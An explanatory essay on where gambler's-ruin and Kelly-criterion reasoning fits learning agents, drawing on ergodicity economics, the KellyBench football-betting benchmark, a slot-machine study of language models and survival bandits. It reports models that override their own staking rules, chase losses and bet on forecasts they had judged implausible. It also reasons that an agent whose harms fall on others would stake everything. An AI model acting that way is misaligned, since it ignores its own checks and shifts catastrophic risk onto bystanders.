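# Where the financial ruin analogy breaks down for learning agents that must avoid catastrophe

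## How betting and insurance theory treats ruin, and what it assumes

In the mathematics of betting and insurance, ruin means losing so much that play must stop for good. A gambler is ruined when the bankroll, the money available to stake, falls to zero. An insurance company is ruined when claims have used up its surplus, the capital it holds beyond what it owes its policyholders. Mathematicians have studied the gambler's case since the seventeenth century and the insurer's since 1903, when the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg wrote his thesis on it. Their results give the exact chance of ever going broke for a given edge and a given amount of money in hand.

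A learning agent chooses actions in sequence and improves from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the usual framework, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. Some of its mistakes are catastrophes, meaning harms that no later good performance can repair. Betting and insurance theory is a natural source of advice for people who want an agent to learn without ever making such a mistake, since gamblers and insurers also want to do well over a long run while avoiding the one loss that ends it.

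Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the overlap with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on one trip in a hundred. A detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The direct route earns more on the average trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points. A robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

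### Unit bets and the gambler's ruin

Take a coin that lands heads with probability p = 0.6 and tails with probability q = 0.4, and a gambler who stakes one unit on heads at even money, again and again, starting with N units. Let r be the probability that he ever finds himself one unit poorer than he is now. Either he loses the next toss, with probability q, and is there at once; or he wins it, with probability p, and must then drop two units, which means dropping one unit twice over. So

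r = q + p r²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. With a favourable coin the bankroll drifts upward, the gambler may never lose that unit, and the smaller solution is the right one. To go broke from N units he has to lose a unit N times over, and because the tosses are independent the probabilities multiply:

P(ruin) = (q/p)^N

For this coin, q/p is two thirds. A gambler who starts with 5 units goes broke with a probability of about 13%. That probability falls to about 1.7% with 10 units and about 0.03% with 20. If the coin is fair or unfavourable, r equals 1, and anyone who keeps playing forever goes broke, however much they started with.

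An online tutorial hosted at Stanford, *The Kelly Criterion*, describes a player who starts with $100 and bets $1 on the same 60% coin 300 times. The player's expected profit is $60. Going bust would take 100 more tails than heads, and the formula gives a chance of about 2 in a billion billion, even with no limit on the number of tosses. This strategy is safe but slow, because the stake stays at $1 while the bankroll grows.

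### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) works out how fast a bankroll can grow if the stake grows with it. Kelly imagines a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the public has them, with occasional errors. Staking everything on every message gives the gambler the highest average capital, but he will go broke with probability one if he keeps betting this way. Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes, *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, give the example of an even-money bet with a two-thirds chance of winning, offered once a day for 20 days. Staking everything each day multiplies the starting fortune by 315 on average, but leaves nothing in 99.97% of cases.

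Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of whatever he has. After W wins and L losses his starting bankroll has been multiplied by (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L. Take the logarithm and divide by the number of bets. As the bets pile up, the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, so the growth per bet settles at

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), so f = p − q, or 2p − 1. This is the Kelly criterion for an even-money bet, which stakes the fraction of the bankroll that maximises its expected logarithmic growth. For the 60% coin, the fraction is 20% and the expected growth is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, about 2.0% per bet.

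Doubling the stake to 40% gives a growth rate of 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6, about −0.24% a bet. Because the coin still favours the gamblers, their average wealth rises by 8% a toss, but the typical gambler's wealth shrinks. After 300 tosses with the expected 180 heads, a gambler staking 20% has about 420 times his starting money, while one staking 40% has less than half of his.

Staking everything means f = 1, and the second term becomes q ln 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the sum is minus infinity however large the finite gain in the other term. A one-in-a-million chance of total loss gives the same result as a 40% chance. Kelly insisted that this has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because logarithms of successive results add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He also noted that if the game stops after a known number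 of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke.

Many bettors use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed part, such as half or a quarter, of what the criterion recommends. On the 60% coin, a half-Kelly stake of 10% keeps about three quarters of the growth (1.5% a bet) and removes most of the large dips. Under the full 20% stake, the expected value of the bankroll's reciprocal stays constant from bet to bet, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The chance that the reciprocal ever doubles, meaning that the bankroll ever halves, is therefore at most 50%; for this coin it lies between 40% and 50%. The same argument with the cube of the reciprocal caps the half-Kelly bettor's chance of ever halving the bankroll at 12.5%.

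### The insurer's surplus

Insurers choose the size of their reserve more than the size of each bet. The standard model starts with a surplus u, adds premiums at a steady rate and subtracts claims as they arrive at random. Ruin occurs when the surplus first drops below zero. Lundberg showed that if premiums exceed expected claims, and very large claims are rare enough, the probability of ruin is at most e^(−Ru), where R grows with the safety margin in the premiums and falls as claims become more erratic. The gambler's formula has the same form, with R = ln(p/q) and N in place of u. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to remain solvent, as the law defines it, through the coming year with probability 99.5%, which allows one failure in 200. A gambler with the 60% coin would need 14 units to bring his chance of ruin below one in 200, over unlimited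 play rather than a single year.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Economists and physicists have argued for years about why anyone should follow Kelly's rule. The physicist Ole Peters starts from the idea of ergodicity. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss that adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and takes 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a toss, but over time one person's wealth falls by about 5% a toss, because a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (2024), the behavioural economist Jason Collins simulated 100 tosses of this game for 10,000 players who each started with $100. Their mean wealth at the end was $22,303 and their median wealth was 52 cents.

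Peters concludes that economics went wrong by judging gambles on their expected values, which an individual could collect only by pooling winnings with copies of himself. Economists had long used expected utility theory to explain why people refuse bets with favourable expected values. In that theory, people weigh outcomes by how useful the money is to them, and a cautious person's utility curve flattens as wealth grows. Peters wants to explain these refusals by the growth rate of wealth over time, without appealing to psychology. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) postulate that individuals maximise the time-average growth rate of their wealth.

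Critics of ergodicity economics answer that it restates Kelly's growth-optimal betting. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call it "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that a general theory of risk cannot leave out psychology. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, solves a standard investment problem with both ergodicity economics and expected utility theory, and gets the same portfolio only when the investor's utility is logarithmic. He also objects that the programme makes hardly any testable predictions. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, say in their *Reply* that Ford and Kay misread the theory and that laboratory experiments favour it. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, maintain that their criticism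 "remains unanswered".

Toda's complaint about testing is now out of date. Collins, a sceptic about much of the programme, describes a 2024 experiment in which the same people made some bets with fixed sums and others with fixed proportions of their wealth. They were close to indifferent to risk when betting fixed sums, and their preferences were close to logarithmic when betting proportions, as Peters's theory predicts. Collins calls this a strong result despite his doubts about the design. The critics seem to have the stronger case on justification, since Peters himself credits Kelly and describes his own contribution as a reframing.

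The dispute between Peters and his critics matters little for ruin. Both sides accept the theorem that a gambler who always stakes everything ends up broke. They disagree about why a sensible person declines to bet this way. Peters explains it by how wealth grows over repeated bets, while his critics explain it by the person's attitude to risk.

In one of Collins's examples, maximising logarithmic utility and maximising the growth rate lead to different choices. Players again start with $100, but heads now adds a flat $50 and tails takes a flat $40. After 100 tosses the mean wealth is $602 and the median is $600, so the time average and the expected value agree and growth looks excellent. Yet 5,433 of the 10,000 players had dropped below zero at some point. A person with logarithmic utility refuses this bet because any chance of hitting zero outweighs everything else. A person who maximises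 the growth rate accepts it, unless there is an added rule that the game ends at zero.

### Traps and regret

Dominik Baumann, who signed the reply to Ford and Kay and is first author of the paper with the delivery robot, has also used the coin in machine learning research. Baumann and colleagues let proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, choose what share of its wealth to stake on the +50%/−40% coin. It learned to stake less than its whole bankroll but still lost money over time. The same algorithm made money when they trained it on a transformed version of its returns, so that it optimised growth. *Beyond expected value* (2025) takes a related approach, blending the usual expected reward with an estimate of the time-average growth rate. So far researchers have tried these methods only in small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or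 landing a spacecraft.

The coin bet has no irreversible state, since a bankroll down 40% can recover. The destroyed robot is in what theorists of learning agents call a trap, a situation that an agent cannot leave and from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. Baumann and colleagues note that time averages and expected values of reward differ when traps exist, and that some known performance guarantees for reinforcement learning assume an environment without traps.

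Ruin ends play, whereas an agent in a trap can keep choosing actions forever, all of them poor. Not every catastrophe traps the agent that causes it, because the irreparable harm may fall on someone else while the agent's own rewards continue as before.

Researchers usually score a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy earns over T steps minus the total the learner earns over the same steps. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average shortfall per step approaches zero. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy is the detour, worth 80 points a trip, and the robot takes the direct route until somebody destroys it on trip 50. It gained 10 points over the reference policy on each of its 49 deliveries, but that lead is gone by trip 56. The destroyed robot earns nothing more and can't use what it learned about the crowd, so its regret keeps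 rising by 80 points a trip indefinitely.

### The seven assumptions

The gambler's ruin formula and the Kelly criterion rest on seven assumptions, and each of them enters at a particular step of the mathematics.

1. What can be lost is one number. The growth rate is the logarithm of one bankroll divided by an earlier one, and N counts units of a single kind. If an agent can lose money, data and somebody's health, there is no ratio to take until someone fixes an exchange rate between them.

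2. The number can be read at any time. The stake is a fraction of the current bankroll, so the gambler has to know the bankroll before each bet. One who believes he has twice what he has will stake 40% of his real money when he means to stake 20%, and on the 60% coin that is enough to turn growth negative.

3. Gains make up for losses. In the equation r = q + p r², the square is there because a win puts the gambler one unit further from ruin. If wins could not refill the account that losses drain, a win would leave him where he stood and the equation would read r = q + p r. Its only solution is r = 1: ruin is certain, however good the odds. Kelly gives a domestic example of the same break. A gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and no reinvesting of winnings, should forget the logarithm and maximise his expected winnings.

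4. The odds are known or can be learned by playing. The stake 2p − 1 contains p. A gambler who takes the 60% coin for a 70% coin stakes 40% and loses money over time. Ferguson shows how to learn: a bettor with no idea of p stakes nothing on the first toss, then a third of his fortune if that toss was a win and still nothing if it was a loss. This works because he sees the result of a toss on which he staked nothing.

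5. The ruin barrier, the level of loss at which ruin occurs, is known in advance. N is the distance to it, and the logarithm plunges to minus infinity at zero and nowhere else. Put the barrier at half the starting bankroll, and the full Kelly stake on the 60% coin, which never brings the bankroll to zero, hits it with a probability of 40% to 50%. A gambler who knows where the barrier lies can apply the fraction only to the money above it.

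6. Any fraction can be staked. The derivative that yields the Kelly stake makes sense only if f can slide between 0 and 1, and Ferguson notes that proportional betting treats money as infinitely divisible. In an earlier post by Collins the best stake on the +50%/−40% coin is a quarter of one's wealth, which grows by about 0.6% a round. Offered the coin for all of his wealth or none of it, the player should refuse.

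7. Whoever bets is the one ruined. The bankroll inside the logarithm belongs to the person who picks f. If he shares in the wins and somebody else bears the losses, the term q ln(1 − f) drops out of his sum, what remains rises all the way to f = 1, and his best stake is everything. A delivery robot that injured a bystander on one trip in a hundred and drove on undamaged would score 90 points a trip on the direct route for ever.

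The robot in the original example breaks two of these assumptions. A hundred deliveries do not earn it a second body, and it cannot send only a fifth of itself through the crowd. Because the robot cannot choose how much to stake, the Kelly criterion reduces to scoring destruction as the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which rules out the direct route. This is the right answer because the detour carries no risk. If the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot, the expected logarithm would be minus infinity on both routes, and the rule could not rank them even though the detour is clearly the better choice.

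## AI agents betting on football: the barrier is known, the odds are not

Betting on football fits the mathematics of ruin about as closely as any task an AI agent can take on. The agent has one bankroll, and ruin means a balance of zero. The agent can see the bookmaker's prices, but the Kelly formula also needs the true probabilities of the results, which nobody knows.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a simulated bankroll and lets them bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. After each matchday, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its new bankroll to its old one. Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. The Kelly criterion maximises the expected value of this total.

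A season has 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' closing odds, and can write and run programs on a computer with no internet connection. It starts with match results going back to 1993 and player statistics going back to 2008. It can back a home win, a draw, an away win, or a total of more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The software then settles the bets, updates the bankroll and releases the new results, which the agent can use to improve its forecasts.

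Five models each bet on the season five times. Every model lost money on average. Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing and three ended with a profit.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
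| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

### Profit requires a better forecast than the market's

Suppose a bettor spreads his whole bankroll over the possible results in proportion to his own probabilities p, at odds with no bookmaker's margin. If the odds imply a probability q(x) for result x, a pound on x returns 1/q(x) pounds, so when x happens his bankroll is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). For an even-money coin, this is equivalent to the Kelly stake. If he gives heads a 60% chance, he puts 60% of his money on heads and 40% on tails, and ends up with 1.2 times what he had after heads or 0.8 times after tails, the same as if he had staked 20% on heads.

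Now average the logarithm of that factor using the true probabilities p*, and add and subtract ln p*(x) inside the sum:

g = Σ p*(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(a‖b) = Σ a(x) ln [a(x)/b(x)], which measures how far the probabilities b are from a and is zero only when they agree. The first term measures how far the market's probabilities are from the true ones, and the second does the same for the bettor's. His money grows only if his probabilities are closer to the true ones than the market's are, so even a bettor who knows a lot about football loses if he knows slightly less than the market.

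Nobody can observe p*, but results give an estimate of the difference through log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, averaged over many events. The bettor's log loss minus the market's is an estimate of −g. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market, by 0.016 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. The models with larger gaps also had worse mean returns. Grady and colleagues name weak forecasting as the main cause of the betting losses, and say poor control of stakes made them worse.

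Whether a forecaster is closer to the truth than the market depends on how one measures distance. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) construct an event with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is closer to the truth than the market by squared error, yet with Kelly stakes he loses 28% of his money on average. Kullback–Leibler divergence explains the loss. By that measure he is further from the truth than the market (2.09 against 1.46), because he gives only 4% to an outcome that happens four times in five. Gu and colleagues derive other staking rules that make a positive expected profit whenever a forecaster beats the market on a chosen score, provided the market is liquid enough. They do not try to control large losses,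 so those rules give no protection against ruin.

### What an overconfident bettor loses

A bettor is offered even money on a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, but he believes the figure is 60%. He stakes 20% of his bankroll, when 10% would maximise his growth rate. His growth rate is 0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8, which is almost zero, at about −0.01% a bet. His 60% is about as far from the true 55% as the market's 50% is, so the two divergences nearly cancel, even though he is right that the coin favours heads.

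If he halves his stake to 10%, his money grows by 0.5% a bet. After 300 tosses with the expected 165 heads, he has about 4.5 times his starting money, while the full stake leaves him with 96% of it. The table shows the growth per bet at different true probabilities for a bettor who believes the chance of heads is 60%.

| True chance of heads | Full Kelly (20%) | Half Kelly (10%) | Quarter Kelly (5%) |
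|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.01% | +1.50% | +0.88% |
| 55% | −0.01% | +0.50% | +0.38% |
| 52% | −1.23% | −0.10% | +0.08% |
| 50% | −2.04% | −0.50% | −0.13% |

For small edges, the growth rate is approximately ef − f²/2, where e = 2p − 1 is the true edge and f is the stake. Growth is highest at f = e and falls to zero at f = 2e. Doubling the best stake eliminates all growth, while halving it reduces growth by only a quarter, so a bettor unsure of their edge is better off staking too little than too much.

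Staking a fraction c of the Kelly amount on a bet with two outcomes is the same as staking full Kelly on a probability that lies c of the way from the market's figure to one's own. For example, if the market's probability is 50%, half Kelly on a belief of 60% is the same stake as full Kelly on a belief of 55%. William Benter, who ran a computer-based betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, both combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets and staked a fraction of Kelly because his estimates could be wrong. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on trading in prediction markets, stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for the same reason.

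Smaller stakes reduce the damage from a bad estimate, but they can't create an edge. In the table's bottom row, every positive stake loses money.

### The bets the agents placed

The season's first match was Burnley, just promoted from the division below, against the reigning champions Manchester City. The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win. In one run, a forecasting program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written put it at 40.1%. At odds of 8.0 a winning pound earns seven more, so the Kelly stake was (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7, or 31.5% of the bankroll. The program staked a quarter of that, £17 out of £220, and added £6 on a draw and £5 on a low score. All three bets lost. (The percentages above don't depend on the size of the bankroll, which Grady and colleagues rescale to £100,000 when they report results.)

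Even with quarter Kelly, the agent staked 8% of its money on a bet that almost certainly had no edge. It then recognised that its program overrated home teams, and rebuilt it to pull its forecasts towards the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll, which had fallen to £135, climbed back to £219 by the end of the season.

In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly stakes but never called it when placing bets. Nine runs had no principled stake rule. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, which returns zero when a bet has no edge. It then sent about fifty malformed commands in a row, and its betting program never ran. One garbled command placed £251, or 98% of the bankroll, on Burnley against Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

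Kimi's other ruined run ended when it overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on the last bet. One bankrupt Gemini run had staked a flat £10 a time and left its Kelly code unused. Another placed thirteen bets at once on the second matchday, totalling 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered. GLM-5's ruined run used quarter Kelly and lasted until matchday 76. Betting a fixed fraction of a shrinking bankroll never reduces it to zero, so that run presumably broke the rule, perhaps by sizing several simultaneous bets as if each were the only one.

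### Luton

Luton Town reached the Premier League in 2023, having last played in the top division in 1992. The match results given to the agents begin with the 1993–94 season, so they contained no Premier League match by Luton. A forecasting program trained on those results has no data on Luton at this level, but it still produces an estimate, and the staking formula uses that estimate as if it were reliable.

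No agent found a general way to handle promoted clubs. One GLM-5 run noticed on the first day that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data. It wrote a rule to skip Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted clubs. A Kimi run used Sheffield United's win rate over three decades to calculate a 233% edge on the club, which was bottom of the league. One GPT-5.4 run set up its program to ignore the identity of unfamiliar clubs, which made it rely on the bookmakers' odds for them.

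Claude Opus 4.6 more than once identified a forecast for a promoted club as implausible but bet on it anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model. The test's design may be partly to blame. To stop agents from using remembered results, Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rules-based strategy and warned that they would otherwise lose their bankroll, which gave them a reason to obey a bad forecast. Claude could still have met this condition and avoided the bet by writing a rule that cut the stake whenever a club had little history.

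### How much one season can show

All 25 runs bet on the same matches, so the season's surprises affected all of them. Grady and colleagues resampled the daily results of Claude Opus 4.6 to see how much luck mattered, and about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. The three profitable runs are therefore weak evidence of skill, as is the order of the two best models.

The bookmaker's margin makes the task harder than the growth formula suggests, because a bettor whose estimates are only slightly more accurate than the market's can still lose money. The odds on Burnley against Manchester City imply probabilities of 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. The excess over 100% was about 5.3% across the season. With that margin, a winning £1 bet on an event with a true chance of 50% returns about £1.90 instead of £2. To break even at those odds, the bettor needs a 52.7% chance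 of winning.

Agents also had to place at least one bet on every matchday. Grady and colleagues added this rule to keep agents from sitting out the season, but a penny was enough to satisfy it, so the compulsory bets can account for very little of the losses. In one run, GPT-5.4 measured its log loss at 0.974 against the market's 0.971, concluded that it had no edge, and placed one-penny bets on 60% of the matchdays.

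The season ended before developers finished collecting the models' training data, so the models may have seen the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that City had beaten Burnley 3–0 but followed its program's recommendation instead of using that result. Such leaks would raise returns, so they don't explain the losses.

Four comparison strategies give some idea of whether profit was possible. A person with two years of experience in football modelling worked for a week and made 5.1% on 39 bets, though his own model gave a 38% chance of a loss over those bets. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model from 1997 lost 15.4%, which is better than three of the five language models. The fourth strategy bet 5% of the bankroll on the favourite each time. One person's small profit is weak evidence that anyone can beat this market with the data provided, and the benchmark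 is more informative about how well agents control their stakes. Agents that kept adapting through the season lost 11.1% on average, against 70.0% for those that never changed anything.

Jacobs's *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* reports different figures because it covers an earlier version of the benchmark, with eight models and three runs each. Grady and colleagues later increased the runs to five and dropped three models, two of which had struggled to operate the betting software.

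Newer models bet on the 2026 World Cup, whose results could not have been in their training data. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches with web search and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. None beat the market's Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), though the best came within 0.002 of it. Returns ranged from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok, and three of the four made a profit.

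Those profits probably came more from how the tournament went than from the forecasts. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, and betting $100 on the market favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models earned. The four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so their profits differed because of how they bet. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but bet against the market favourite 58% of the time, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Each model got a fresh $100 for every match, so none could go bankrupt. The World Cup results suggest that the models' forecasts have moved close to the market's, but they don't show whether newer models could avoid bankruptcy over a whole season.

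### Language models at a slot machine

A simpler game separates the choice of stake from the difficulty of forecasting. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, since revised), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six language models $100 each and a simulated slot machine. It pays three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so a player loses 10% of every stake on average. The Kelly fraction is (2 × 0.3 − 0.7)/2, or −5%, so the right stake is zero. A model could stop at any time. Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100.

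With fixed stakes, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own stakes, the range was 5% to 72%. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, did worst, going from 0.4% to 72.3%. After a single loss, models that chose their stakes raised their bet as a share of their remaining money by 58% on average. With fixed $10 bets, that share rose by only 10%, and only because the balance had fallen.

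To test whether larger bets alone explained the difference, Lee and colleagues ran a version in which the fixed bet equalled the maximum allowed to models that chose their own bets. Averaged over three models, those that chose their bets still went bankrupt more often at each of four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points. They usually bet less than the maximum and kept playing.

In a further test, LLaMA went bankrupt far more often when it could change its stake each round. With a stake fixed at $70, it went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85%. Part of that jump may be arithmetic, because a player who loses $70 has $30 left and can't cover another $70 stake. Many fixed-stake games also contained no bet at all,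 so the gap partly reflects whether the model started to play.

The title overstates the evidence, and Lee and colleagues state that "addiction-like" refers to a pattern of betting, not to craving. The models are also older and mostly smaller than those in KellyBench. But the result matters for borrowing from betting theory, because the option to stake a small fraction protects only a bettor who takes it, and these models chased losses when they could choose their stakes. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that showed a gap.

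### Learning the odds with small bets

A bettor who does not know the odds can keep his stakes small while he learns them, because he sees the result of a toss no matter how little he bets on it, as in Ferguson's example.

Thomas Cover gave a general method in *Universal Portfolios* (1991). He wrote about dividing money among stocks, but the coin is the simplest case. Divide the starting money equally among imaginary bettors, one for every fixed way of splitting a bankroll between heads and tails. Each of them keeps to his own split on every toss, and they never exchange money. After n tosses with W heads, their combined wealth is the starting money multiplied by

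2ⁿ / [(n + 1) C(n, W)]

where C(n, W) is the number of orders in which W heads can fall among n tosses. The best of the imaginary bettors turns out to be the one whose split matched the actual share of heads, W/n. The combined wealth is always at least 1/(n + 1) of his. With a biased coin his wealth grows exponentially, while n + 1 grows only in step with the number of tosses, so the learner's growth per toss approaches that of the Kelly bettor who knew the odds from the start.

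After one head, the method puts a net third of the bankroll on heads, the stake Ferguson recommends after a first win. Over 300 tosses with 180 heads, the learner ends with about 30 times his starting money, while a Kelly bettor who knew the bias ends with 420 times his. Not knowing the bias cost the learner a lot of money, but no run of bad luck could have taken him to zero.

*Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) uses the same idea to design learning algorithms. On toss t, its bettor stakes (heads − tails)/t of his current money, counting the tosses so far, and backs tails if the figure is negative. He stakes nothing on the first toss and half his money on the second. In a learning algorithm, an error signal replaces the toss and the program's current setting replaces the amount bet. The algorithm's step size then adjusts itself, so engineers don't have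 to tune it by hand, and its total loss can exceed that of doing nothing by at most its small imaginary starting bankroll.

These guarantees hold for any sequence of results, even one an opponent picked to do harm. They keep the learner's wealth above zero but protect against little else. If a fair coin lands heads in 150 of 300 tosses, Cover's learner is left with only about 7% of the money it started with. A learner that must take an action fully or not at all lacks even this protection.

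The guarantees are also relative to the best fixed split, and in football no split stays best for long, because teams change and clubs arrive from other divisions. The bookmaker takes a margin on every bet, so the best fixed rule for an agent without an edge is to stake as little as possible. In the run that switched to penny bets, GPT-5.4 arrived at that rule from its own results.

### Six of the seven assumptions hold

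KellyBench satisfies nearly all the conditions of ruin theory. The only thing the agent can lose is its bankroll, and it can check the balance at any moment with a command. One profitable Gemini run calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 written into its code, but it could have read the real balance. Gains make up for losses, as the climb from £135 back to £219 showed. The ruin barrier is zero, and an agent can't overshoot it because the software refuses any bet larger than the balance. Within that limit, the agent can stake as little as a penny. The bankroll also determines the agent's own reward, so the agent bears the ruin in the sense the formula requires, even though the money is simulated.

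The assumption about the odds fails because the agents did not know the true probabilities. Each matchday brought new results, but on average the agents did not learn fast enough to catch up with the market. For a club like Luton, they had almost nothing to learn from at the start.

A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount does not survive this failure, because the formula assumes his estimate is correct. Staking a fraction of that amount lets him survive it. The fraction should shrink as the estimate gets weaker, until he stakes only a penny when he has no reason to think he knows more than the market.

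## A drug trial run like a bankroll: can recoveries pay for harms?

The football agent won back its early losses and ended the season with about as much money as it started with, because a pound won replaces a pound lost. In a drug trial, it is much harder to defend the assumption that one patient's recovery makes up for harm to another.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, motivate their model with a trial of two medicines. Patients arrive one at a time and receive one of them. The aim is to cure as many patients as possible without knowing at the start which medicine is better. Riou and colleagues add each patient's outcome to a running total and stop the trial if the total falls to a threshold, which they suggest an ethics committee could choose beforehand.

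### The survival bandit

Without the threshold, this is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in machine learning that takes its name from the slot machine. An agent has several arms to pull, each with fixed odds that it does not know, and has to divide its pulls between trying the arms out and using the one that looks best. The survival bandit adds a bankroll:

1. The account opens at B, a positive number.
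2. The agent chooses a medicine for the next patient.
3. It observes the outcome, a number between −1 and +1. A cure is positive. The number is negative if the medicine fails to cure the patient or its side effects outweigh the benefit.
4. It adds the outcome to the account. If the account is at zero or below, the trial stops for good. Otherwise the next patient arrives, until T patients have had their turn.

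Let +1 be a cure and −1 a serious harm. A medicine that cures 60% of patients and harms 40% then has the same odds as the 60% coin. A trial with B = 10 has a 1.7% chance of ever stopping early, the same as a gambler's chance of going broke with 10 units.

Riou and colleagues are interested in trials where B is much smaller than T, since only a small fraction of the patients who take part should suffer. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment freely at the start because they have plenty of time to use what they learn, but here a bad run among the first few patients ends the trial.

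### No policy is best for every pair of medicines

In the ordinary bandit, the regret of good algorithms grows only logarithmically with T. Riou and colleagues prove that once the account can run out, whatever policy the agent follows, there are medicines for which some other policy does better by an amount proportional to T.

Suppose one medicine cures 60% of patients and harms 40%, and the other does the reverse. If a doctor happens to prescribe the good one throughout, the trial has a 1.7% chance of stopping early with B = 10. A doctor who doesn't know which is which can do no better, in both possible arrangements at once, than to set aside 5 units for each medicine. The bad one will certainly use up its share, so the trial stops early if the good one does too, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵, or 13.2%. A surviving trial gains about 0.2 points per patient, so the extra risk lowers the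 expected total by about 230 points over 10,000 patients and 2,300 over 100,000. No policy can match the first doctor's result and also match that of a doctor who happens to choose correctly when the medicines are swapped.

The general bound has the same form. Let medicine k cure a share c_k of its patients and harm a share h_k, with no change in the rest, and divide B into shares B_k, one for each medicine. The benchmark is

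P(ruin) = Π min(1, (h_k/c_k)^(B_k))

where the product runs over all the medicines. A policy with a lower chance of ruin than this for one set of medicines has a higher one for some other set.

An agent reaches the bound by keeping a separate account for each medicine and prescribing a medicine only while its account is above zero. The chance of ruin is the same however the agent chooses among those medicines. But a few unlucky patients can make the agent drop the best medicine for good. Riou and colleagues therefore let the agent redivide the total among all the medicines each time the total has grown by a set amount, so the agent can experiment more freely. They prove that this policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better for some medicines without doing worse for others. The proof requires the agent to know T in advance and covers only outcomes of −1, 0 and +1. For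 outcomes in between, the result is still a conjecture.

### A healthier account after 40 harms

Suppose the 60/40 medicine cures 60 of the first 100 patients and harms the other 40. An account that started at 10 would now be at 30, and the chance that the trial ever stops would have fallen from 1.7% to about one in 190,000. The trial would continue even if the medicine harmed each of the next 29 patients.

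This is correct for a gambler, who can use 20 extra pounds to cover 20 later one-pound losses. But the 60 recoveries benefited the patients who recovered, and that benefit can't be transferred to patient 101.

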